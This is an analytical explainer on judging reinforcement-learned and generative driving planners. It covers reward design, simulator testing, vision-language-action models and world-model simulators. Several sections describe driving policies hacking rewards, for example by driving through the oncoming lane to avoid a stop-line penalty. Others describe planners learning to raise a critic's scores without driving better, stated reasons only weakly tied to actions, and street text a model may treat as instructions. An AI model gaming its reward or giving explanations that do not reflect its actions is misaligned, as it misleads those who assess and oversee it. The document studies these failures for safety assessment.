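Of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could test this way, seven gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

A stricter check is to find the crash rate at which the reward rates driving no better than staying parked. For the example reward on the 1 km trip, that rate is two crashes for every safe arrival, or one collision per kilometre driven. Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still rate better than staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety is irrelevant. US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, according to figures that Cusumano-Towner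 and colleagues cite. To break even at that crash rate, the example reward would need a collision penalty of 829 million.

With such a large penalty, an unskilled policy could learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the policy improves.

The break-even point also does not predict how a trained policy will drive. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Under that reward, a policy breaks even when half of its trips fail, yet their basic self-play policy caused a collision in only 2.1 per cent of test scenes, because avoiding collisions still earned more. The size of the penalty relative to the goal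 reward matters most when progress and safety conflict, as they do in the merge.

The remaining checks concern the design of the reward. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward was based on a driving habit instead of an outcome. Penalising lane changes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. A reward can also omit something that matters or count the same thing twice. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably, so the reward's effects in untested conditions were unknown. An assessor needs to know the reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, but only one of the ten papers studied in detail fully reported all four. If a collision ends the run, for example, the policy also loses all later reward, which adds to the penalty by an amount that depends on the discount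 factor.

### Loopholes and missing terms

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found a subtler case when they tried to reproduce GigaFlow on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a policy. Their simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had avoided the line by driving through the oncoming lane. Most of the others occurred because the test simulator, unlike the training simulator, penalised cars that had crossed the line legally but were not fully inside the junction when the light turned red.

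Exploiting a loophole in the reward function raises the total reward, so the total cannot reveal the loophole. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run with bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two totals. If the bad run scores higher, the reward function is flawed.

A missing reward term is easier to find by testing the behaviour directly. Sisask and colleagues gave no reward for obeying stop lines and treated them as yield signs. In 63 test encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the car on the main road gave way 59 per cent of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one encounter, so the policy had probably not learned what the lines meant. There were no collisions, so a collision count alone would have missed the problem. *AXE* (2026), a planner fine-tuned with PPO for a simulation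 contest, has a similar gap. It can drive through a red light because its planner labels do not include the state of traffic lights.

Adding more terms to the reward makes the total harder to interpret. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) points out that safety, comfort, efficiency and legality are all combined into a single number. Yang and colleagues add that researchers usually set the weights by hand, and that a combined score can rise because one easy component improved. As with closed-loop driving scores, an assessor needs to see each component separately.

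### Errors in the simulated world

RL searches for whatever earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only there. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, cars took sharp bends at physically impossible speeds because the simulator did not limit tyre grip. The team added friction and also varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration commands. Without that variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a more detailed simulator. Exploited simulator errors show up as impossible manoeuvres or as a sharp drop in performance when the same policy drives in a simulator built by someone else.

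A simulator can also penalize good driving. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, describes tests in which the scoring ignored traffic lights, and the other cars replayed recorded movements. A car that stopped correctly but pulled away late was hit from behind by a replayed car that could not brake. A policy trained on that score would learn to avoid stopping.

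States that training never reached are harder to notice because they appear in neither the reward nor the training log. *SAFER* (2026) tests a planner that keeps adapting a learned world model while it drives in simulation. The planner's performance improved in the towns where it drove during adaptation and stayed the same in the other two. Adding a penalty for risk cut pedestrian collisions from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 km, which is still very high. Assessors can find such gaps by comparing the situations in the training runs with those in the operational design domain, and by testing on roads and types of encounter kept out of training.

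The other road users are also part of the simulated world. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies only against replayed human traffic. These policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with that traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when copies of the policy drove the other cars. Self-play can produce the opposite problem, a policy that relies on others to make room. Sisask and colleagues saw their car pull out to overtake and meet an oncoming vehicle. Both braked in time, but neither gave way, and the car stayed blocked. An assessor can reveal this dependence by testing the same policy against several kinds of simulated driver, including careless and uncooperative ones.

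A policy can also drive competently but in a way that people misread. Cornelisse's basic self-play policy slipped through narrow gaps and reached its goal in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for a version trained to stay closer to human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a lawful but unnatural manoeuvre can confuse nearby drivers and lead to a rear-end collision. A score that counts only at-fault collisions would usually omit that crash. The test report should therefore also count crashes in which someone else hit the car, and compare the car's speeds, gaps and braking with those of human drivers.

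### GigaFlow

GigaFlow trained one network of six million parameters to control cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. It ran 38,400 simulated worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users, on randomly distorted versions of eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road. The reward covered reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues varied the reward weights between road users, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. When controlling a road user, the network received that user's weights but not anyone else's, so it had to cope with drivers whose habits it couldn't observe.

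Most simulated driving soon became routine, and the policy learned little from it. Training therefore discarded up to 80 per cent of the samples, those with outcomes close to the critic's prediction. A full run covered 1.6 billion km and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated cost of under $5 per million km, that comes to less than $8,000.

The same policy beat the best specialised systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without training on any of them or on any human driving. Waymax replays scenes from Waymo's recordings, with simple rules controlling how fast the other vehicles move. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. After reviewing every collision, the team judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. It attributed the rest to other vehicles' unavoidable behaviour or to scenes that began with a collision.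 On nuPlan, the team blamed none of the 15 collisions on the policy.

In a separate test on GigaFlow's own simulator, cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents, more than three times the human distance between police-reported crashes. This is weak evidence about real roads, because copies of the policy controlled all the other traffic, with settings that put safety first, and the team had reduced the random disturbances in how vehicles moved. The Waymax scenes are each under 100 metres long, so that whole test covered at most 4,400 km, or about 880 km per avoidable collision. This isn't a rate for ordinary driving either, because the scenes contain many merges, turns and other interactions, but the gap between the two results is large enough to suggest that the test conditions matter a lot.

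Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception. The policy received a list of nearby road users, with some noise added and some objects hidden, whereas a real car has to produce that list itself. *SHRED* (2026) adds that GigaFlow's pedestrians and cyclists moved by the same equations as its cars and got their goals in the same way. Training with these pedestrians may therefore prepare the policy poorly for a child who runs out from behind an SUV.

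The result has also been hard to reproduce. On one set of CARLA routes, the better of the two policies from Sisask and colleagues scored 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for GigaFlow. Their networks were a tenth of the size of GigaFlow's and trained on far less driving. One of the two policies collided with other road users about as rarely as GigaFlow on CARLA, but lost points for ignoring red lights and stop signs and for leaving its route. Policies may therefore learn to avoid collisions through self-play more readily than they learn to obey traffic law.

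It is also unclear how much of GigaFlow's success came from self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) trained one policy by self-play and another as the only learning car in mixed traffic. Self-play gave no consistent advantage on six closed-loop tests, even with twice as many training updates. That experiment had far fewer cars and far less driving than GigaFlow, so scale or varied traffic may explain more of GigaFlow's robustness than self-play does.

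### Fine-tuning planners that already drive

Many projects fine-tune an imitation-trained planner by sampling several trajectories for the same scene, scoring each one and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. Yang and colleagues note that this method can't reinforce a manoeuvre the planner never samples, and that the planner learns almost nothing from a scene in which all the samples score alike.

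*RAD* (2025) fine-tuned a camera-based planner in three-dimensional reconstructions of recorded streets. The planner collided a third as often as planners trained only by imitation on the same amount of human driving. The test also took place in reconstructed streets, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real ones.

In *RAD-2*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied RL mainly to a separate scoring network. A diffusion model proposes trajectories, and the scorer learns from closed-loop driving which of them lead to good outcomes. A single reward gives little guidance on how to adjust every point of a trajectory, but it is enough to train a network that outputs one score. The collision rate was 56 per cent lower than that of strong diffusion planners. The team also reports that the system felt safer and smoother in real urban traffic, which is encouraging but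 doesn't show how often it crashes.

The way RL scores a plan strongly affects how well the trained planner drives. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) adapted a released planner to a new vehicle and tested it on 180 events chosen from the original planner's failures. The original succeeded in 82.2 per cent of them. After imitation and RL with a reward for each planned trajectory, success was 78.1 per cent. The trained planner's trajectories had a small offset, and in closed loop the car repeated it with every new plan. When the RL stage instead moved the simulated car along its plan and scored what followed, success rose to 95.2 per cent. Without the imitation stage, the same RL method reached 84.8 per cent, and the car stalled in 14.1 per cent of events.

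Cornelisse and colleagues trained their policy from scratch by self-play, with a penalty for deviating from a small imitation model trained on 30 minutes to three hours of human driving. In 10,000 test scenes with replayed human traffic, at-fault collisions fell from 213 to 62. Those with a change in velocity above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from about 50 to about one. However, the share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6 per cent to between 1.2 and 1.4 per cent, and the overall score hardly changed. On the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate was still 2.1 to 2.8 per cent.

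*Improving While Deployed* (2026) found that optimising for predefined collision-avoidance goals worked well when oncoming traffic moved predictably, but helped little in other difficult encounters. A method that learned from human drivers' takeovers raised the overall success rate from 70.87 to 81.60 per cent.

Together these studies give good evidence that RL after imitation, or combined with it, reduces collisions in simulation. They don't establish a collision rate on real roads. A 56 per cent reduction also doesn't show whether a planner meets a budget of $10^{-4}$ per encounter, because that depends on the collision rate after the reduction.

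### What developers disclose

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls closed-loop simulation essential for "unlocking powerful techniques like Reinforcement Learning". This doesn't establish how much of the policy in its cars comes from RL. Waymo does say that a separate onboard layer, which checks every proposed trajectory, incorporates RL techniques. The company also uses a learned critic to find undesirable driving in simulation and on the road. This critic isn't necessarily the value-estimating network that the term refers to in RL training.

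PlusAI says it trains its SuperDrive system for heavy trucks with self-play and more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. It claims that the system's safety is "now moving beyond human capability", but gives no crash rates to support this. It also says a learning system "isn't a safety case on its own", and describes a separate safety layer that screens the planner's trajectories. The company mentions strict constraints against intentional collisions and leaving the road, but not their weight relative to progress, so an outsider can't calculate how much collision risk would be acceptable under the reward.

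## Judging generative planners and vision-language-action models

Many planners that developers fine-tune with RL are generative, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) often generates a written reason before the path. An assessor has to judge the whole distribution of paths a planner can generate, because the car may drive any of them, and decide how much weight to give the written reasons as evidence.

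### How a planner samples a path

Suppose a van has stopped in the middle of a wide one-way street, and half the recorded drivers passed it on the left and half on the right. A generative planner can choose one side. Training on squared error would instead produce the average of the two paths, as with the child who may stop or run on, and here the average path runs into the back of the van.

*Alpamayo-R1* represents each of its 64 waypoints by an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the path bends), so a path consists of 128 numbers. Its flow-matching decoder works as follows:

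1. The software draws all 128 numbers at random from a bell curve.
2. A network takes this noisy plan, along with the model's internal representation of the images, the car's recent motion and the written reasoning. It outputs a direction of change for each number.
3. The software moves each number a tenth of the way in that direction and goes back to step 2, ten times in all.
4. Simple equations of motion turn the accelerations and curvatures into positions.

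To train the network, the developers mix a recorded plan $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions $t$:

$$a_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{with the target output} \quad a - \epsilon$$

If the human braked at 3 metres per second squared ($a = -3$) and the noise was 1, the target is −4. In use, ten steps of −0.4 would lead from 1 to −3.

At the van, pure noise doesn't indicate which side the recorded driver chose, so the network's first output points towards the average of the two. After a few steps the plan leans slightly to one side. This makes that side more likely, and the remaining steps move the plan further towards it. Few samples end in the middle, though some can because a trained network only approximates the ideal one.

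A token-by-token planner works more like a language model. It divides the range of each number into bins, gives every bin a token, and draws the tokens in order:

$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{128} p(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, x)$$

Once the first few curvature tokens bend left, the later ones usually continue left, because each depends on those before it. The planner can't change an early token, whereas flow matching adjusts the whole path at every step.

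*Alpamayo-R1* uses such tokens in training but not for driving. Generating a path as tokens took 222 milliseconds, compared with 9 for flow matching in five steps. The developers also tested a faster token planner that compresses the path into six tokens. In simulation, it drove an average of 0.59 km between events for which it was at fault (leaving the road or coming too close to another road user). Flow matching averaged 1.27 km with the same model size and training data, and 97 per cent of its paths had comfortable accelerations, compared with 44 per cent for the six-token planner.

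### One unsafe path in a million

A planner that draws ten paths a second draws 36,000 an hour. If one path in a million is unsafe, the car gets an unsafe one about every 28 hours. That rate is 360,000 times the limit of $10^{-7}$ dangerous misses an hour in the pedestrian example, but most of these unsafe paths would do no harm.

If a stray path accelerates the car sideways at 3 metres per second squared, the car moves only 1.5 centimetres sideways before the next plan replaces that path. A single stray path matters more when the car must brake immediately. Suppose a car at 17 mph can just stop short of a pedestrian by braking at 6 metres per second squared. If a stray path delays the braking by a tenth of a second, the car hits the pedestrian at nearly 7 mph.

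Replanning helps if the next path is likely to be safe. As with a detector's misses, that depends on whether the failures cluster. Every row of the table has the same average of one unsafe path in a million. Under the table's assumptions, a crash requires five unsafe paths in a row, and the paths drawn within a scene are independent.

| Where the unsafe paths occur | Average time between crashes |
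|---|---|
| Anywhere, with equal probability | Longer than the age of the universe |
| In one three-second scene per 83 hours, where 10% of paths are unsafe | About 350,000 hours |
| In one three-second scene per 833 hours, where every path is unsafe | 833 hours |

The second planner crashes about 28 times as often as the limit allows, and the third about 12,000 times as often. An average rate of unsafe paths therefore can't support a safety claim by itself. Three million samples from one scene, all of them safe, would show with 95 per cent confidence that at most one path in a million is unsafe in that scene, but not in any other. Testers learn more by drawing fewer samples from each of many scenes.

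Ranking candidates with a scoring function may not reduce the risk either. Suppose a planner draws 64 candidates, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe. About one set in 15,600 then contains an unsafe path. A random choice would pick that path one time in 64, which brings the risk back to one in a million. The scorer only helps if it picks the unsafe path less often than a random choice would, and a scorer that rewards progress may pick it more often, because cutting in front of a lorry is quicker than waiting. The scorer also cannot help when it and the planner rely on the same perception and that perception has missed a pedestrian.

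If engineers fix the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, the same input gives the same path on the same hardware and software, so they can reproduce a failure. Fixing the seed does not make unsafe paths rarer, because the seed only determines which inputs lead to them, and no two inputs on the road are identical. Starting every plan from the same noise may also make successive plans agree, which would make the car less likely to waver between left and right but more likely to persist with an unsafe choice.

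### Alpamayo and SimLingo

*Alpamayo-R1* generates its reasoning before the path, so the text can influence the path. It learned from structured explanations for 700,000 video clips. A labeller chooses at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lane, and may cite only causes visible in the preceding two seconds, so that the explanation doesn't refer to something the driver had not yet seen. Large general-purpose models wrote most of the labels, and people supplied or checked roughly a tenth.

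Its successor, described in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), has a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model and a 2.3-billion-parameter diffusion decoder. It takes four frames from each of up to seven cameras, plus text and the car's recent motion. Besides a path and a reason, it can output a manoeuvre label such as "yield", answer questions about the scene, and label clips for training other models.

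*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen et al., 2025) describes a much smaller VLA, with about a billion parameters, that drives only in simulation. It receives one camera image, the car's speed, and either two GPS points on the route or a command such as "turn left". It first generates a comment on what the car should do and why, then outputs two sets of points. One gives the car's position every quarter of a second and sets the speed, and the other gives the path at every metre and sets the steering. Training penalises the distance from recorded points, so this part of SimLingo is an ordinary supervised regressor. At the stopped van, it could still average the paths around the two sides, unless the comment had already specified one.

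Developers hope that written reasoning will help in rare scenes, where there are few examples to imitate. On a set of challenging clips, *Alpamayo-R1* had a 12 per cent lower error than a version fine-tuned without reasoning. That error was measured on the best of six sampled paths, but the car drives only one. For a small version of the model, the best of six was 0.96 metres from the human's path on average, and the path it rated most likely was 2.12 metres away, though the two figures may come from different clips.

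The closed-loop evidence is thinner. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, *Alpamayo-R1* left the road in 11 per cent (±2 points), compared with 17 per cent (±3) without reasoning. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, or roughly from three scenarios to two, with error margins of 2 to 3 points. The paper reports this as a 25 per cent reduction. The distance between at-fault events hardly changed, at 0.87 km compared with 0.86. Other traffic followed its recorded movements, and the team discarded events in which the car strayed more than four metres from the recorded path.

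Renz and colleagues found no statistically significant gain from having SimLingo generate a comment before acting. It completed 67.3 per cent of its test routes without an infraction with the comment and 64.8 per cent without it, but results varied by more than two points between training runs. They suggest that a benefit may require better reasoning data, which the structured explanations used to train *Alpamayo-R1* are an attempt to provide. A larger model adds little on average. On 913 simulated scenes, NVIDIA reports a score of 1.50 ± 0.13 for Alpamayo 2 Super and 1.37 ± 0.10 for its 10-billion-parameter predecessor. Their best-of-six errors were almost the same, at 0.911 and 0.916 metres. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored higher than both on NVIDIA's own test of driving reasoning.

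### Answers that ignore the image

A model can give a sensible answer about a street without using the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models on 20,498 questions in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, using clear images, 15 kinds of degraded image, and no image. The table gives five models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent, and people given clear images scored 93 per cent.

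| Model | Clear image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |

The first three did about as well without the image. The questions name the camera and the object's position in the frame, which is often enough for a good guess. In the dataset the team drew its questions from, "going straight" was also the right answer to 78.6 per cent of questions about the car's own movement, so a model could score well on these by always giving that answer. The team rebalanced the answers for its own benchmark.

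Automatic grading can also hide the problem. Another language model graded GPT-4o's answers to open questions about planning, and gave them 75.8 points out of 100 with clear images and 73.2 with no images. People did clearly worse when the images were degraded, while most models' results barely changed. Many models expressed uncertainty only when the question mentioned the snow or the broken camera, but a car has to notice a blocked camera without being told. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but blanking the image is still an easy test for any new model.

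*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether models can identify which objects affect a car's driving. In one example, a car passes a green light with a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked car on the shoulder. The light affects what the car does now, the pedestrian would affect it if they stepped out, and the parked car has no effect. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of such questions correctly. Four did worse than chance, which is about 46 per cent for this mix of questions. Models fine-tuned for driving scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models they were built on, so this fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing knowledge.

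Chembu and colleagues also asked the models for a new path under a changed premise, such as the light having been red. Models with better answers did not produce better paths, and many either overreacted or kept to their original path. Only ten of the models were driving models, too few to rule out a moderate correlation between answer quality and path quality. Of the 1,000 path questions, 791 concerned what the car would have done in the past, a format the driving models had not trained on. The result is still a reason to test answers and driving separately.

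### Whether the stated reason causes the action

A VLA might generate "slowing for the pedestrian" and slow down, even though something other than the pedestrian caused it to brake. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the action. Faithfulness is harder to establish than agreement between the words and the path.

Developers can train a model so that its text and its path agree. For *Alpamayo-R1*, a rule-based program extracted the intended manoeuvre from the text and checked whether the path matched it. The table compares versions of a small model, each adding one reward.

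| Training | Grade for reasoning (0 to 5) | Text and path agree | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Adding a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Adding a reward for agreement | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Adding a reward for safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding the reasoning alone made the text more convincing and less consistent with the driving. The agreement reward corrected this, but close encounters fell substantially only with the safety reward. A model can earn the agreement reward by describing a manoeuvre it would have chosen anyway, so a high score does not show that the reasoning influenced the choice.

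To find out, someone has to change the reasoning and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving VLAs, including *Alpamayo-R1* and the later Alpamayo 1.5. They replaced a sentence such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" with one stating that the path was clear, and had the model generate a path from the altered text and the original images. Since any rewording might shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

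$$\Delta = d(\text{path after changed meaning},\ \text{original path}) - d(\text{path after paraphrase},\ \text{original path})$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two paths. Changing the meaning of the text moved the path much less than blanking the cameras did. A driver who loses all sight of the road should react strongly, so this is a demanding comparison, and the text may still have some influence.

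In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to remove the object that a model had named as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared between 104 and 164 such cases for each of three models. From both experiments, they concluded that the models' reasoning is only weakly tied to their driving. One limitation is that they left the record of the car's recent motion unchanged, so if the car was already braking for a pedestrian, the input would still include that braking after the pedestrian was removed.

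Earlier work suggests the same. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the written reasoning lowered planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them a lot. This resembles the inertia problem in imitation learning. However, Manalu and colleagues note that the study compared models trained with and without reasoning, so it did not test whether a trained model relies on its own text. A human evaluation in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found no conclusive link between a leading driving VLA's performance and the quality of its explanations. The same paper trained a critic to spot contradictions between observations, reasoning and actions. Using the critic as a reward made the reasoning more consistent and the driving more robust in unfamiliar scenes.

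These findings are compatible with the gains reported for *Alpamayo-R1*. Training on explanations may teach a network to represent pedestrians better, even if the sentence it generates on the road hardly affects the path. A weak link between sentence and path can also make the car safer, because a wrong sentence does less damage if the path also depends directly on the images. But it makes the explanations less reliable as evidence. If a car hits a child and its log contains the words "yielding to child", an investigator can't conclude that the planner was responding to the child. The text is still useful for searching recordings and choosing cases for people to review.

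### Instructions from passengers and from the scene

A VLA that accepts spoken or typed requests can receive dangerous ones. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, examine requests to reverse, turn, accelerate or overtake, and conclude that whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation. Reversing may be fine in an empty car park but deadly if a child is behind the car. Their hazard analysis of SimLingo, which they use to build safety-case patterns, therefore covers safe instructions as well as dangerous ones. Refusing every request could also be dangerous, since a passenger may be asking the car to stop for something its cameras missed. As with a detector, the assessor needs the rates of both errors, accepting unsafe requests and refusing safe ones.

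SimLingo learned from artificial examples to tell the two apart. Ordinary recordings are of little use for this because the right action is usually obvious from the image, so the model can ignore the words. Renz and colleagues therefore computed several possible futures for the same scene, including lane changes, sudden acceleration and driving into objects, and marked which were safe. In normal use, the model should reject the unsafe ones. A flag in its input switches off this rejection so that researchers can check whether the planned path follows the words, without driving it. Training on these examples raised the share of instructions followed in that mode from under 30 to 73 per cent. This is good evidence that language can steer the path, but it does not measure how reliably the model refuses unsafe instructions. A production car would also need protection against anyone setting the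 flag.

Text in the street can cause a related problem, because a model that reads road signs can also read posters, shop fronts and the backs of lorries. It processes these words in the same network as its instructions, so it may treat them as instructions too. Testers can add irrelevant or misleading text to a scene and check that the car's path stays the same. They can also check that the car still obeys real signs and temporary roadworks notices.

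### Response time and the model that ships

*Alpamayo-R1* took 99 milliseconds to respond, including 70 to generate 40 tokens of reasoning. A version that output only a path took 29 milliseconds. At 17 mph, a car travels about half a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds. The token-by-token version took 312 milliseconds, in which the car would travel 2.4 metres. Generating 100 tokens of reasoning at the same rate per token would take about 175 milliseconds, too long for ten plans a second if each plan waits for the text. The number of denoising steps is fixed, but the length of the text varies, so the developer has to cap it and test what happens when the cap cuts a sentence short.

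NVIDIA measured those times on a workstation graphics card. Alpamayo 2 Super is far larger and used about 70 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor. NVIDIA intends to run the large model in the cloud and smaller models derived from it in cars. According to a Japanese conference report, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), the version for vehicles will have about 2 billion parameters instead of 34 billion, and a separate layer will choose between its path and a conventional system's.

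Two methods produce the smaller model. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of the large "teacher". In quantisation, the developer stores each parameter with fewer bits, which slightly changes every calculation. A student can match its teacher closely on average but still lose behaviour that appears in only a few training scenes, and those rare scenes are the main reason for building a large teacher. The student can also reproduce the teacher's explanations without learning whatever connection they had to the teacher's driving.

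NVIDIA's published scores for Alpamayo 2 Super are for the 34-billion-parameter model, so they cannot replace tests of the compressed model in the car. A single model name may also cover versions trained differently. Manalu and colleagues describe the *Alpamayo-R1* they tested as trained only with supervision, whereas NVIDIA's paper also covers versions trained with RL. The assessor should test the exact compressed parameters on the vehicle's own computer, with the shipped car's cameras, prompt, text limit, sampling settings and number of denoising steps, and repeat the tests when any of these changes.

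## Using generative simulators for training and test evidence

Developers have to run a planner through many dangerous encounters before release, but these are rare on the road and too risky to stage in large numbers. Developers increasingly generate them with a world model, a learned simulator that can misrepresent streets and drivers' behavior.

### From recorded drives to generated ones

A log replay shows the planner what the sensors recorded. If the planner brakes where the recorded car drove on at 17 mph, the images still change as if the car were moving at 17 mph. Software can instead reconstruct the street in three dimensions and render it from the car's new position, as in the *RAD* experiments. Waymo (2026) notes that such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, because no camera captured the view from there.

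A world model generates the missing view. It learns the distribution of the next frame of sensor data $x_{t+1}$, given the earlier frames, the car's actions $a$ and any conditions $c$ that a tester sets, such as the weather:

$$p_\theta\big(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_t,\; c\big)$$

Driving logs suit this kind of training because they pair each frame with the car's speed and steering. To simulate a drive, the software gives the world model a short stretch of real sensor data. The planner then chooses an action, the world model generates the next frame, and the planner responds. Other road users are part of the generated scene, so they can react to the car.

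Hu, Russell and colleagues at the London company Wayve described a generative simulator in *GAIA-1* (2023). It was trained on about 4,700 hours of driving in London. One network turns each image into a list of tokens. A second network predicts the next image's tokens from earlier images, text and the car's movement, much as a language model predicts words. A diffusion model then turns the tokens into video. Its successor, GAIA-2 (2025), generates several camera views at once and lets testers set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users.

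Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, instead builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, in the form its own sensors would record. Testers control the World Model through driving inputs, text, and the layout of the scene, including traffic lights and other road users. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into simulated camera and lidar data.

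### Rare events, training and regression tests

Waymo's examples of rare events include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down lorry facing the wrong way. Its engineers can also take a recorded drive in which the car yielded and check whether it could have gone ahead safely.

Generating an event does not show how often it happens. If $f_k$ is the share of real encounters that are of type $k$ and $p_k$ is the planner's failure probability in that type, the overall failure rate is

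$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_k f_k\, p_k$$

A world model can help to estimate $p_k$, the probability that a planner fails in a scene of type $k$, but $f_k$, the share of encounters that are of that type, has to come from road data. For example, a planner might fail in 1 per cent of generated scenes in which a child runs out. Such scenes would add $10^{-6}$ to its overall failure rate per encounter if they made up one encounter in 10,000, and $10^{-4}$ if they made up one in 100.

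World models also suit reinforcement learning (RL), because they generate what the car's sensors would record after each of the policy's actions. This takes far more computation than updating a list of road users, as GigaFlow did, and Waymo says that keeping long simulations stable is hard. The company built a more efficient version of its model for scenes that take time to play out, such as two cars negotiating a narrow lane.

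In a regression test, developers run an old and a new version of the driving software through the same scenes to check that an update has not made it worse. Many simulator errors affect both versions alike, so the comparison can be sound even when neither failure rate is accurate. The comparison is unreliable if the update changes how much the software depends on a simulator error. A difference between the versions may also be due to chance. If the old version fails in 5 of 1,000 generated encounters and the new one in 10, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30 per cent of the time.

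### Waymo's critic

Waymo uses a learned critic to examine the millions of miles its fleet drives each week and tens of billions of simulated miles. The critic looks for unsafe or unlawful driving, rough braking and awkward turns, so engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. Waymo says it uses a critic because the driving software would otherwise risk "grading its own homework".

Like a detector, the critic can raise false alarms and miss real problems. Engineers notice the false alarms when they review flagged drives, but they find the misses only if they also review drives that the critic passed. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen passed drives and find no problems, they can be 95 per cent confident that at most about one passed drive in 1,000 is bad. That limit is still ten times the budget of $10^{-4}$ in the pedestrian example.

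Testers can check the critic more quickly by planting failures. For example, they can delay the planner's braking by half a second, run it through a set of scenes and count how many of the resulting near misses the critic flags. They should keep some of these tests, or a second critic, out of development, because a planner that trains on a critic's scores can learn to raise those scores without driving better.

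### How generated evidence goes wrong

A generated video can look convincing even when its physics is wrong. For example, a world model that also determines how quickly the car slows might let it brake at 8 metres per second squared on a road that allows only 6. From 17 mph, the simulated car would stop in 3.6 metres, while a real one would need 4.8. With a pedestrian 4 metres ahead, the simulated car would stop in time, but the real one would hit the pedestrian at about 7 mph. Developers can avoid this error by calculating the car's motion with conventional equations and using the world model only to generate the sensor data. The world model could still make other errors, such as generating a pedestrian who walks behind a van and never reappears.

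Generated lidar is especially hard to check when it shows events that nobody has recorded. People can tell whether a generated elephant looks right on camera, but Waymo would need real lidar returns from elephants to know whether the generated returns are accurate. This hardly matters for elephants, but the same problem affects unusual loads, costumes and mobility aids, which a robotaxi is much more likely to meet.

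The world model can also leave out rare behaviour. If it never generates the kind of pedestrian that the detector cannot find, the detector could complete a billion simulated encounters without a miss while the real car misses more pedestrians than its budget allows. Running more simulations reduces random error but does not correct this one.

Generated drivers may be too cooperative, because most recorded drivers brake or make room when they have to. If 1 in 100 real drivers refuses to let a merging car in, but only 1 in 1,000 generated drivers does, a planner that relies on other drivers giving way will crash about ten times as often on the road as in simulation. Testers can script aggressive drivers through the layout controls, but this covers only the behavior they think to script.

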